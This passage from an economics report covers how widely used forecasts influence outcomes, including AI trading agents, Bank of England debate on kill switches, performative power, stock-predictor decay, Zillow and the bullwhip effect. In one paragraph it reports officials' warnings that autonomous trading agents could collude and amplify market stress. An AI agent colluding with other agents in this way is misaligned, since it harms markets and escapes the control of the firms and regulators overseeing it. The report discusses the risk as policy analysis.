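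Rules on concentration among technology suppliers come closer to limiting reliance on the same forecast. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to assess whether they depend too heavily on a few suppliers, and Britain has its own rules for critical suppliers. Legislators mainly had outages and cyberattacks in mind. A supplier whose model never went down but gave all its customers the same bad forecast could meet the usual standards of reliability. None of these rules caps the share of decisions that can rest on one model.

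Firms can also act on the same forecast at different times. If the 100 shops sharing an error of 10 packs ordered over five days, 20 shops a day, the factory would receive orders for 200 unwanted packs a day instead of 1,000 at once, and might warn the later shops. Similarly, when the futures contracts in the S&P GSCI, a commodity index, near expiry, the index moves to new contracts over five business days, a fifth each day, and the funds that track it do the same. But the schedule is public, and the economist Yiqun Mou found in 2011 that other traders could profit by trading ahead of it.

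Random timing is harder to exploit than a fixed schedule. The London Stock Exchange ends its auctions at a random moment within a 30-second window, so nobody can time an order for the last instant. Random delays would have to be much longer to spread out a wave of selling, and the sellers who happened to wait longest would get the worst prices.

### Testing how firms behave together

Most required tests of trading algorithms cover one firm at a time. Under the EU regulation, for instance, a firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. In a broader exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms what they would do in an imaginary ten-day market shock. The Bank combined their answers, told them how conditions had changed as a result, and asked again. Some funds had been counting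 on loans that the banks did not intend to make, a mismatch that no firm could have found in its own plans.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is now running a project with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to develop simulations in which the participants are AI agents (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Some of the simulated fund managers are large language models and others follow simple fixed rules. The researchers will compare how the managers divide their money between investments, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. The BIS also plans to explore interventions that change the agents' behaviour.

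The project was still under way in June 2026, and its results could affect which limits make sense. If agents moved together because their instructions were alike, for example, spreading firms across more vendors would not help much. Researchers can also put an agent through the same crisis a thousand times with small changes, which they can't do with a human fund manager. But the simulated agents may differ from those that firms use, so regulators would still need access to the real ones.

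### What the Bank of England proposed in 2026

Bank of England officials have become more worried about AI trading over the past two years. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's committee for risks to the financial system as a whole, the Financial Policy Committee, discussed how firms' use of AI models might threaten financial stability in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). In October 2025 Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026 the Bank wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms did not yet seem to have adopted the more advanced forms of AI (Bank of England, 2026). The Bank also rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and pointed to its work on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing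 AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, went further in June in the speech *Agents of change* (2026), warning that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. Breeden raised three possible remedies for the simulations to explore. Markets could be made resilient enough to withstand the agents' behaviour, developers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives, or authorities could introduce guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches that limit or stop trading across the whole market. Breeden presented these as research questions and did not propose a rule. Even so, Reuters described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough (Seers, 2026).

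Building public goals into agents would address the problem of agents behaving alike most directly, but it is the least developed of the three ideas. An agent told to avoid worsening a crash would have to know whether others were selling too. If it held back while they sold, its owner would bear the loss, so firms would have little reason to adopt the goal unless their competitors had to as well.

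In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Collusion is a different problem from monoculture. Limiting any one vendor's share would not necessarily prevent it, since agents built by different companies might also learn to cooperate.

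Two weeks later, the Financial Policy Committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual AI agents and groups of them, and that common technologies and providers were tying the financial system more closely together. The report also describes crowding that it does not attribute to AI. Hedge funds have been using borrowed money to make similar trades in several countries' government bonds, and market intelligence suggests that their selling helped to push up French borrowing costs. The effects on other markets were limited. A rule that covered only AI agents would not address this kind of crowding.

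Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's reasoning that agents could speed up withdrawals of bank deposits as well as sales of investments, even if every agent did what its designers intended. Banks and regulators would then have less time to respond. Stock exchange halts don't cover deposits, so slowing a run on a bank by AI agents would require other limits. Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

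The agents the committee described, which work as intended, are also a problem for kill switches. Breeden's example was a market meltdown caused by faulty models, but a monoculture could cause one without any model being faulty. The official in charge of the switch would then have to decide within seconds whether ordinary selling had become dangerous.

A switch that turned off only AI agents would remove buyers as well as sellers. Suppose that during a fall, there are as many buy orders as sell orders, and agents place 80 per cent of the buy orders but only 60 per cent of the sell orders. Switching the agents off would leave twice as many sell orders as buy orders, and prices would fall faster. Firms would also still hold whatever their agents had already bought, because cancelling orders doesn't close positions.

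One response is to halt all trading at once and reopen with an auction, which collects buy and sell orders before setting a price. This treats people and software alike and doesn't require anyone to identify the faulty model. Another response is to add buyers. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks set up lending or purchasing facilities that start automatically under preset rules, because officials who had to meet first might act too late. Such a facility could encourage firms to take more risk, since they would know when help was coming.

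For now, a switch that worked only on highly autonomous agents would affect few firms. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80 per cent of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, according to Business Quarter. Forty-six per cent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. But a person who approves every trade can still follow the same forecast as everyone else, so the number of autonomous agents is a poor measure of how many decisions rest on the same models.

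## The case that most forecasts change little, and how influence is measured

On the fifth view, most forecasters can ignore their own influence because it is so small. A baker who forecasts Saturday's sales and bakes that many loaves hardly changes how many people want bread. The port authority had a strong influence because every haulier read its forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the general point that influence depends on reach. A navigation service with millions of users can shift traffic, but loses some of that influence whenever a competitor takes some of its users.

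Competition also corrects mistakes. If the followers of a bad forecast bid a share price too high, other traders can profit by selling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a model in which competition between just two firms with interchangeable services leaves neither with any power to steer its users, because they can switch to the other firm.

The remedies in the earlier sections all have drawbacks, such as publishing some bad forecasts or skipping some good promotions. Where forecasts have little influence, the remedies bring almost no benefit, as the weak version of the coin example showed. Supporters of the fifth view would therefore use them only where somebody has measured a real influence.

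Evidence from Wisconsin's schools supports the view that most forecasts change little. For about a decade, schools there used a system that predicts which pupils will drop out, so that staff can help them. If the help works, some pupils who were predicted to drop out should graduate, making the predictions less accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how Juan Perdomo and colleagues used this idea in 2023 to test for influence. The system ranked pupils accurately, but the researchers estimated that it had raised graduation rates by only a single-digit percentage, and they could not rule out that it had no effect.

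The weak point of the fifth view is that an effect nobody has measured may still be large. The effect is also harder to measure than it seems.

### What old records leave out

Schmitt's proof that past data cannot reveal the influence of a model that has not yet acted uses a simple equation:

Y = μ(H) + βA + ε.

Y is the outcome, such as tomorrow's price change, and H is what the forecaster knows today. μ(H) is the average outcome if nobody acts, A is the size of the action, and ε is chance. The feedback coefficient β is how much one unit of action changes the outcome.

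Suppose a share has risen by 1 per cent on average on the day after a certain signal, and nobody has ever traded on it. A fund now plans to buy one unit whenever the signal appears. If β is 0, the share will still rise by 1 per cent. If β is −0.5, it will rise by half a per cent, and if β is −1, it won't rise at all. The records fit all three possibilities equally well, because A was always zero. If the fund goes on forecasting 1 per cent, its influence will add 0, 0.25 or 1 to its expected squared error, depending on β. Another decade of records would give a better estimate of the 1 per cent but no information about β. Testing the model on live prices without placing orders wouldn't give any information about β either.

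Starting to trade may not be enough either. If the fund always buys in exact proportion to the signal, no statistical method can separate the effect of its orders from whatever the signal predicted. The coffee buyer who ran promotions only in quiet weeks had the same problem.

### What random actions reveal

Schmitt also proves that if some of the variation in the actions is random, ordinary regression can estimate β. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, and is larger when the actions vary little independently of the signal.

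Even a randomised test can take a long time to detect a small influence. Suppose a fund tosses a coin each day to decide whether to place its usual order, which moves the price by 0.1 per cent, while other causes move it by about 2 per cent. After n days, the comparison between trading days and skipped days has a standard error of 4/√n per cent. For the effect to be twice its standard error, the fund needs 6,400 days, or about 25 years of trading. If it traded 100 unrelated shares, it would need 64 days.

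Online companies can gather data much faster. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes an experiment at Thumbtack, a marketplace where customers look for local professionals. The company randomly swapped pairs of results in half of its search traffic and left the other half unchanged. It used 11 different swaps, each on about 4.5 per cent of searches. By comparing the two halves, the company could also measure any harm from the swaps.

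A cut-off can sometimes replace deliberate randomisation as a way to measure a forecast's influence. Suppose a school gives a tutor to every pupil whose predicted risk of not graduating is above 30 per cent. Pupils at 29 and 31 per cent are nearly alike, but only those at 31 per cent get a tutor, so any large difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the tutoring.

### When influence is small enough to ignore

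Not every model needs an experiment. Schmitt gives an upper limit on how much a model's influence can change its expected error:

change in error ≤ L × average of (κ × size of action).

L again limits how fast the loss can change, and κ is the most that one unit of action can move the outcome. A simple model that controls a lot of money may be less safe to judge on past data than a complicated one that controls little.

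For the fund whose orders move the price by 0.1 per cent, the average miss can change by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is trivial for a forecast that typically misses by more than 1.5 points. But if the model predicts an average gain of only 0.2 per cent, the fund's own order may use up half of that gain. Influence that is negligible for judging accuracy can therefore still matter a great deal for deciding how much to buy. To apply the limit, the fund must also know κ, or at least a safe upper estimate of it, before it acts.

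### How the better model becomes the worse one

Schmitt's other main result is about choosing between models. Suppose the outcome is a signal H plus noise. An accurate model forecasts H, and a cautious one forecasts a quarter of H. When people act on a forecast, they push the outcome the other way by γα times the forecast, where γ is the strength of the feedback and α is the adoption intensity, which rises as more money follows the model. In Schmitt's example γ is 1.35, which gives these expected squared errors:

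| Adoption intensity | Accurate model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| About 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

A company choosing on past data would pick the accurate model, which has less than a third of the other's error. Above an adoption intensity of about 0.44, however, the cautious model is the better choice. It improves as more people use it, because their trading shrinks the outcome towards its low forecast.

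Retraining would help at lower intensities. At 0.44, an accurate model that its owner kept retraining would settle on forecasting about 63 per cent of H, and its error would return to 0.25. But above about 0.74, γα is greater than 1 and retraining overshoots, as it did at the port with the strong reaction.

Schmitt invented the 1.35 figure, so the example doesn't show how common such reversals are. As real evidence, Schmitt cites the losses of funds with similar strategies in August 2007 and the weakening of stock-return predictors after publication.

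### Stock predictors before and after publication

Academic papers have identified many characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to a company's assets. Publication tells every trader about the pattern at once, so comparing returns before and after publication gives some idea of how much that knowledge affects them.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 predictors from 80 papers. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it rated best and betting against the fifth it rated worst. The average return was 0.58 per cent a month in the years the original papers covered. It was 26 per cent lower than that between the end of those years and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication.

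The middle period helps separate luck from the effect of publication. If a predictor looked good only by luck, its returns should fall as soon as the original data end, even before publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at most 26 points of the fall to luck and at least the other 32 to traders who learned from the papers. Trading data fit this explanation. After publication, trading volume in the relevant shares rose, and short sellers, who profit when prices fall, shifted towards the shares with the lowest predicted returns. Returns fell most in the third and fourth years after publication, so a company that tested its influence for only a year could miss much of the effect.

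Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, cast doubt on the role of publication in making predictable returns fade. They compared about 200 published predictors with predictors found by a computer search of 29,000 accounting ratios. After the original sample periods, the published predictors kept 53 per cent of their returns and those from the computer search kept 51 per cent. Since patterns that came from no paper faded about as much, luck or cheaper trading may explain most of the fading.

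This objection is serious but not decisive. Many of the predictors the computer found resembled published ones, so trading on the papers could have eroded both. McLean and Pontiff also checked for market-wide changes by comparing each predictor with the others in the same month. With that comparison, the extra fall after publication is about 23 per cent of the original return instead of 32, based on their reported figures.

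Two later studies give mixed support. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that the year of publication alone explains 30 per cent of the variation in how much the risk-adjusted returns of published strategies fall. But newer papers may report patterns that are both better known and more likely to be luck, and the other important factors were signs of overfitting. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, tested 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable fall after publication only in the United States. The predictors' success abroad suggests they were not just luck, and the American fall fits a market where more traders can exploit them cheaply. Publication probably reduces returns by something under a third, but this estimate covers all the traders who read a paper and can't show much about any one of them.

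### How an order moves its own price

Market impact, the price change caused by one's own trading, roughly follows a square-root law:

price change ≈ σ√(Q/V).

Here σ is the share's typical daily movement, Q is the size of the order and V is the day's trading volume. Schmitt calls the law a robust regularity and cites a 2005 study by Robert Almgren and colleagues, although that study estimated a power of 0.6 rather than a half. More recently, Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa examined eight years of trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found a power of about 0.49.

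For a share that typically moves 2 per cent a day, an order for 4 per cent of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.4 per cent. An order a quarter of that size still moves it by 0.2 per cent, twice as much as it would if the effect were proportional to order size. This is a difficulty for the fifth view, because small orders influence the price more than in proportion to their size.

Firms rarely place such an order all at once, since the shares on offer at any moment are a small fraction of the day's volume. They split it into hundreds of pieces and trade over hours or days, which gives new sellers time to arrive. Waiting is also a risk, because the price may move for other reasons before the firm has finished. Almgren and Neil Chriss worked out in 2001 how a trader should balance that risk against the effect of trading faster. Splitting hides the order's influence, because each piece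 has an effect too small to notice and the public record doesn't show which pieces belong together. The influence is still there, since the square-root law describes the effect of the whole order.

The law also implies that a profit-seeking firm's trading will have a large effect relative to the price change it forecasts. Suppose a firm correctly predicts that a share will settle 0.3 per cent higher. Its buying pushes the price up, and it gains from buying more until the price has risen by the full 0.3 per cent. With the numbers above, that takes an order for 2.25 per cent of the day's volume. The firm pays on average 0.2 per cent above the starting price and keeps a profit of 0.1 per cent. Its trading produces the entire rise it predicted, but that rise is small compared with the share's ordinary daily movement.

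These estimates can overstate how much a firm's orders move prices, because firms buy when they expect a price to rise, and some of that rise would have happened anyway. Placing orders at random would separate the effect of the orders from the rise the firm predicted, but few firms want to pay for trades they have no other reason to make.

### An experiment on search rankings

A search engine ranks results by predicting what users will want, and the ranking affects what they click. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect without the search companies' help. They built a browser extension that rearranged the results of Google and Bing searches at random before the page appeared. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google.

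In the usual order, Google's first result received 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, its share fell to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. For searches where Google displayed a box of shopping results, the researchers also compared pages with and without the box and advertisements. Moving the first result down one place and adding the box and advertisements reduced its clicks by 66 per cent.

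The experiment estimates performative power, which is the most that a firm could change its users' outcomes, on average, by changing its algorithm:

P = max over actions a of the average of E|z(u) − z_a(u)|.

Here z(u) is what user u does now, and z_a(u) is what the same user would do if the firm took action a. Because the definition takes the largest effect of any possible action, testing a few actions gives only a lower limit. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced the measure in *Performative Power* (2022), where they applied it to an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added about half a click per hundred views, which was 21 per cent more than the second slot normally received.

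A platform's influence on a market depends on how much of the market's traffic comes through it, as well as on how far it can steer its users. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a shopping site that gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, with 70 per cent of those visitors arriving while the site ranks first or second. If Google could divert about 53 per cent of that 70 per cent, it would control 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or roughly 30 per cent, of the site's traffic. It would control much less of the traffic to a site that got few visitors from Google.

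The researchers contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact numbers may not hold for everyone. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a two-place move. The experiment also can't show what would happen if the order stayed worse for months, since users might learn to look further down the page or switch search engines.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks, so a company that retrained its ranking on clicks could find support for several different orders. Relevance still mattered, since Google's own first choice got more clicks when placed first than the alternatives did.

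### What went wrong at Zillow

The American property company Zillow publishes an estimated value, called the Zestimate, for most homes in the country. Sellers can use it to set their asking prices, which then feed into later estimates, so an error could become self-fulfilling. In a 2022 study, Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu found that sellers did respond to the Zestimate and that Zillow quickly updated its estimates after a home went on sale. But in their simulations an initial error eventually died out, partly because of safeguards in Zillow's algorithm. This is what one would expect from a self-fulfilling forecast with moderate influence, where each round passes on only part of the error.

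Zillow also began buying homes in 2018, planning to repair and resell them, and in 2021 it started using the Zestimate as an opening cash offer for some of them. That November it announced it would close the business. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million in one quarter, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. Zillow may have misread the market, or its own actions may have moved the market against it.

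Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021, well under 1 per cent of American home sales. Its purchases were concentrated in a few dozen cities, so it may have raised some local prices. But its rival Opendoor bought about 15,000 homes in the same quarter, many in the same cities, and stayed in business. Zillow's errors had also gone both ways. Earlier in 2021, prices rose faster than it expected and it made more on each home than planned. When price growth slowed, it was left with homes it had paid too much for. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that managers had raised offers to win more purchases, which would be a business decision, not a forecasting error.

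Acting on the estimates may have hurt Zillow in another way. Suppose half of a company's estimates are 5 per cent too high and half are 5 per cent too low, and owners know what their homes are worth. Only those who get the high offers will sell. The estimates are right on average, but the company overpays for every home it buys. On 9,680 homes worth $300,000 each, it would overpay by about $145 million. The company's offers change which homes it owns without changing the price of any home in the city.

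The evidence therefore suggests that Zillow's loss came mainly from ordinary forecast error and overly generous offers, partly from selection, and probably to a small extent from Zillow's own effect on prices. Public data can't show exactly how much each cause contributed. If Zillow had randomly varied its offers between similar neighbourhoods, later sales of other homes nearby would have shown how much it was affecting prices.

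### Sorting systems by strength and severity

Since nobody can run a careful experiment on every model, *When Predictions Shape Reality* proposes first sorting models on two scales. One is the strength of influence, meaning how much using the model changes the data its owner later uses to train or test it. The other is how serious the consequences of that influence are. A hurricane forecast can save thousands of lives and still score low on both, because it doesn't change the storm.

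| Strength of influence | Minor consequences | Medium consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Earthquake aftershocks | Retail demand | A one-time market exploit |
| Medium | Music recommendations | Online shopping recommendations | Bail decisions |
| High | Characters in computer games | Surge pricing for taxis | Credit scoring |

Where influence is weak and the consequences are minor or medium, the paper recommends ordinary monitoring. Where influence is stronger but the consequences are minor, it recommends letting algorithms manage the feedback, for instance by retraining. All the systems in the last column need human governance, however weak their influence. The written rules don't cover surge pricing or shopping recommendations, although elsewhere the paper suggests algorithms for both.

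The paper acknowledges that its ratings are subjective, and its rating for retail demand depends on which outcome is considered. It rates the influence of retail forecasts as low because what shoppers want mostly doesn't depend on what a shop stocks. That is reasonable for shoppers, but a shop's forecast also largely determines its orders, which are the demand that its supplier has to forecast. Because a model's influence can differ between outcomes, a company would have to rate each one separately.

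### What follows for the five views

The measured cases support the view that most forecasts change little when people are free to ignore the forecasts or lack the resources to act on them, as in Wisconsin. That view holds up much less well where software turns the forecast directly into an action, as in search rankings and trading. A company should check how much of the outcome its software determines before assuming that its influence is small.

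Retraining looks safe for forecasts like the Zestimate, where errors seem to fade. It is a poor test of quality for search rankings, because users' clicks partly follow whatever order the company chose. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a firm's performative power sets an upper limit on what it can gain by steering, so choosing forecasts by their results offers the most to firms with a lot of this power. The randomised records that conditional forecasts need can also be used to measure influence.

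McLean and Pontiff's study also offers some evidence for limiting reliance on shared forecasts. Before publication, a predictor's returns moved with those of other unpublished predictors and hardly at all with those of published ones. After publication, this reversed. Traders who had read the same literature were apparently buying and selling together. An experiment in which one firm randomises its own orders would not detect this, because everyone else would trade as before.

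A vendor of purchasing software could measure the software's influence by releasing a new forecasting model in some randomly chosen regions and holding it back in others for a year or more. It would need to record every forecast, the order that followed and any change a human buyer made. Comparing forecast errors would show whether the model was accurate, but the vendor should also compare suppliers' prices, shortages and the size of orders further up the supply chain. Repeating the trial with a tenth of a region's shops using the model, and then with most of them, would show whether the influence grows in proportion to the model's use or faster.

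## Do forecasts amplify swings in supply chains?

A shop orders coffee according to its sales forecast, its wholesaler forecasts from the shop's orders, and the roaster forecasts from the wholesaler's. If each overreacts slightly, the orders reaching the roaster can swing widely even when shoppers buy about the same amount each week. Executives at Procter & Gamble named this the bullwhip effect after noticing that orders for Pampers nappies varied far more than sales to parents did, according to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*.

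Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs of coffee a week. It aims to have two weeks' expected sales in stock or on order, and it forecasts sales by averaging the last five weeks. If it sells 110 packs one week, its forecast rises by 2 and its target by 4. The shop therefore orders 114 packs, 110 to replace what it sold and 4 to reach the new target. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, and the shop orders 96 packs although it has just sold 100. A single rise of 10 packs in sales has made the wholesaler's orders rise by 14 and later fall 4 below normal.

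### The Beer Game

In the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from MIT that researchers now also give to AI agents, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much beer to order or brew. Beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Holding a case costs 50 cents a week, and owing one to a customer costs a dollar. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

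*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1989, analysed 11 beer-distribution games played by 44 students and executives. Customer demand rose by 4 cases a week, but factory orders rose by 28, to an average peak of 32. The variance of factory orders was 5.5 times that of retailers' orders. Stocks ran out all along the chain, and then the beer that everyone had ordered arrived all at once. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings that used only information available to the players. Sterman discarded most of the 48 games he collected because of bookkeeping errors, and the discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings.

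To explain the swings, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer already on order).

Here a is how quickly the player tries to close a gap, and b is the share of outstanding orders that the player takes into account. The average b was only 0.34. Sterman compares ignoring outstanding orders to ordering another dinner whenever the waiter passes because the first hasn't come. One factory player had a b of zero and ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall every week. Since beer took three weeks to arrive, the player ordered roughly twice what was missing before any of it came. The player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later had 69 cases it couldn't sell. Another factory player counted everything on order, and that factory's orders varied less than the orders it received.

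Afterwards, Sterman asked players to draw what customers had bought. Most drew a surge to between 12 and 40 cases a week, then a collapse, and some refused to believe the real figures. The players' own orders had caused the swings, but they thought they needed better forecasts of customer demand. Sterman concluded that even a perfect forecast wouldn't stop a manager who ignores outstanding orders from ordering too much.

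Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, judge the players less harshly, because nobody had told them how demand behaved and they could reasonably take a rise in orders as a sign of more to come. But Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ran a version of the game in which every player knew the range of possible demand and how likely each level was, and orders were still amplified. Uncertainty about demand therefore can't be the whole explanation. The mistake isn't permanent, since Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly with practice.

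Sterman thinks that real managers remember what they have ordered, but he suggests that the same problem arises between competitors, because firms don't know their rivals' outstanding orders. If ten firms each build a factory in response to a shortage, each may be unaware of the other nine.

### Four causes, and which depend on forecasts

Lee and colleagues proved that the bullwhip effect can occur even if nobody makes a mistake. They began with a retailer that never updates its forecast, pays nothing extra to place an order, and always buys at the same price from a supplier that never runs out. That retailer's best policy is to reorder whatever it has just sold, so its orders vary exactly as much as its sales. Lee and colleagues then removed the four conditions one at a time, and each change made orders more variable.

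| What changes | What the retailer does | Does this depend on a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| It updates its forecast | Orders extra after a good week and less after a bad one | Yes, of sales |
| The supplier may run out | Orders more than it needs, to get a larger share | Yes, of shortages |
| Each order has a fixed cost | Saves up its needs and places one large order | No |
| The price varies | Stocks up when the price is low | Only of prices |

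Better sales forecasts don't reduce the fixed cost of ordering, which can greatly amplify swings in orders. Suppose 100 shops each sell about 20 packs a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and order once every five days. If 20 shops order each day, the wholesaler's daily total is typically within about 50 packs of 2,000. If each shop orders on a random day, Lee and colleagues' formulas give the daily total a standard deviation of about 400. If all the shops order on Monday, the wholesaler gets orders for 10,000 packs that day and none for the rest of the week, and the standard deviation is 4,000. Some manufacturers received more than 70 per cent of their monthly orders in the last week of the month, partly because customers ran their planning software on the same schedule. A company that installs AI forecasting could easily blame or credit the forecasts for a change caused by the ordering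 schedule.

### How much a moving average adds

The coffee shop's reaction to one busy week leads to a general formula, which Chen and colleagues published in 2000 in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*. Let p be the number of weeks in the average and L the lead time, the number of weeks' expected sales that the shop must have in stock or on order. One extra pack sold raises the average by 1/p and the target by L/p, so the next order rises by 1 + L/p. When that week leaves the average, the order falls by L/p. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variances of the two effects add up:

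order variance ÷ sales variance ≥ (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

The two sides are equal if the shop's target depends only on average sales. A shop that also adjusts its safety stock after every forecasting error makes its orders even more variable. The formula assumes that the shop can return unwanted stock for free, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption made little difference.

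For the coffee shop, L is 2 and p is 5, so orders have at least 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12 times the variance of sales. Averaging ten weeks instead of five reduces this minimum to 1.48. But if sales rise permanently, the ten-week average takes ten weeks to catch up, and the shop may run out of stock in the meantime.

Equally accurate forecasts can affect suppliers differently. Many firms use exponential smoothing, which gives recent weeks more weight than older ones. Chen and colleagues compared it with a moving average that had the same typical error. With the coffee shop's numbers, exponential smoothing raises the variance of orders to 2.87 times that of sales, compared with 2.12 times for the moving average. A vendor that tested both methods on past sales would have no reason to prefer either, even though exponential smoothing is worse for the wholesaler.

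In this example the shop is reacting to noise. When sales in different weeks are independent, last week's sales don't help predict next week's, so the best forecast is a constant, and using it would remove the amplification. When sales do follow a pattern, a better forecast can increase the amplification. Suppose that half of any rise or fall in sales carries over into the next week, and that goods take two weeks to arrive. In Lee and colleagues' model, a retailer with the best possible forecast then places orders with 2.6 times the variance of its sales. If the retailer used cruder software that missed the pattern and never changed its forecast, its orders would vary only as much as its sales, though it would run out or overstock more often. A more accurate AI forecaster could therefore make orders steadier for some products and more erratic for others.

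### What sharing sales data can do

Three firms in a row, each with a lead time of 2 weeks and a five-week average, amplify swings in turn if each sees only the orders it receives. The second firm amplifies swings that the first has already amplified, and the third amplifies them again. The third firm's orders therefore have at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times the variance of shoppers' purchases.

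If all three firms can see the shop's sales and base their forecasts on them, the lead times add up instead, and the formula with L = 6 gives about 6.3. The result is lower because each firm responds to the busy week by adding the same 4 packs to the order it receives, so the original 10 extra packs become 14, then 18, then 22. Without shared data, each firm multiplies the increase by 1.4, and the third firm orders 27 extra packs.

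Sharing data therefore reduces the amplification but doesn't remove it, even when every firm uses the same data and forecasting method. Longer averages would help more here: if the three firms shared no data but each averaged over ten weeks, the third firm's orders would have only about 3.2 times the variance of sales. Shorter lead times also help and, unlike longer averages, don't make firms slower to notice a real change.

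Lee and colleagues went beyond data sharing and suggested letting one firm forecast and order for the whole chain, as Procter & Gamble did for nappies at Walmart. This is compatible with the case for limiting how many decisions rest on one forecast, because that case concerns competing firms rather than firms in the same chain. When a shop, its wholesaler and its roaster use a single forecast, it replaces three successive reactions to the same sales. If 100 competing shops use one, however, they lose the differences between them that would otherwise cancel out. A software vendor that sells to a whole industry could do both at once, the first reducing swings in the roaster's orders and the second increasing them.

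### What company data show

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) found amplification in fewer places than the theory suggests. The study used monthly figures for American industries to check whether the goods flowing into an industry varied more than its sales. Wholesale industries showed the effect, but most manufacturing industries did not, and retail industries generally did not. Industries with very seasonal sales tended to smooth their orders. A toymaker, for instance, can spread production for Christmas over the whole year.

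Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied data from 1974 to 2008 on more than 4,000 individual companies and found amplification in 65 per cent of them. On average, the variance of what a company bought or produced was 15.8 per cent higher than the variance of its sales. The median increase was 6.7 per cent. Retailers were the only sector with no amplification on average, which agrees with the earlier study.

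The results differ mainly because Cachon and colleagues combined companies' data into industry totals. Firms smooth the seasonal changes they can predict and amplify unexpected ones. The unexpected changes largely cancel out in an industry's total because they happen at different times for different firms, while seasonal changes such as the Christmas rush remain because they affect all the firms at once.

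Suppose each of 100 firms has sales with a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from surprises and 20 from the seasons. Each firm amplifies the surprises to 100 and smooths the seasonal part to 15, so its orders have a variance of 115, 15 per cent more than its sales. If the firms' surprises are independent, the industry's sales have a variance of

100 × 80 + 100² × 20 = 208,000,

and its orders have a variance of

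100 × 100 + 100² × 15 = 160,000,

which is 23 per cent less. Every firm amplifies, but the industry smooths.

Bray and Mendelson found the same reversal in their own data. When they grouped companies into increasingly broad industries, the average amplification fell from 15.8 per cent to 5.5, 1.2 and then −1.7 per cent. The other study's results also fit this explanation. Only 39 of its 75 industries amplified swings in the raw figures, but 61 did after the researchers removed seasonal changes. So whether a supplier faces amplified orders depends on whether it sells to one firm or a whole industry.

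Swings in firms' orders cancel out only if the firms are surprised at different times. If all 100 firms in the example faced the same surprises, or relied on a forecast that made the same mistakes for all of them, the industry's orders would vary 15 per cent more than its sales, just as each firm's do. Companies that move to a common AI forecast could therefore create a bullwhip effect in an industry that has never shown one, even if no company's own orders became more erratic.

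A third study, *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* by Olov Isaksson and Ralf Seifert (2016), linked American suppliers to their major customers. On average, demand was 90 per cent more variable for the supplier than for the buyer. This is much larger than 15.8 per cent, but it compares two firms' demand instead of one firm's purchases and sales, and some of the variation may come from the supplier's other customers.

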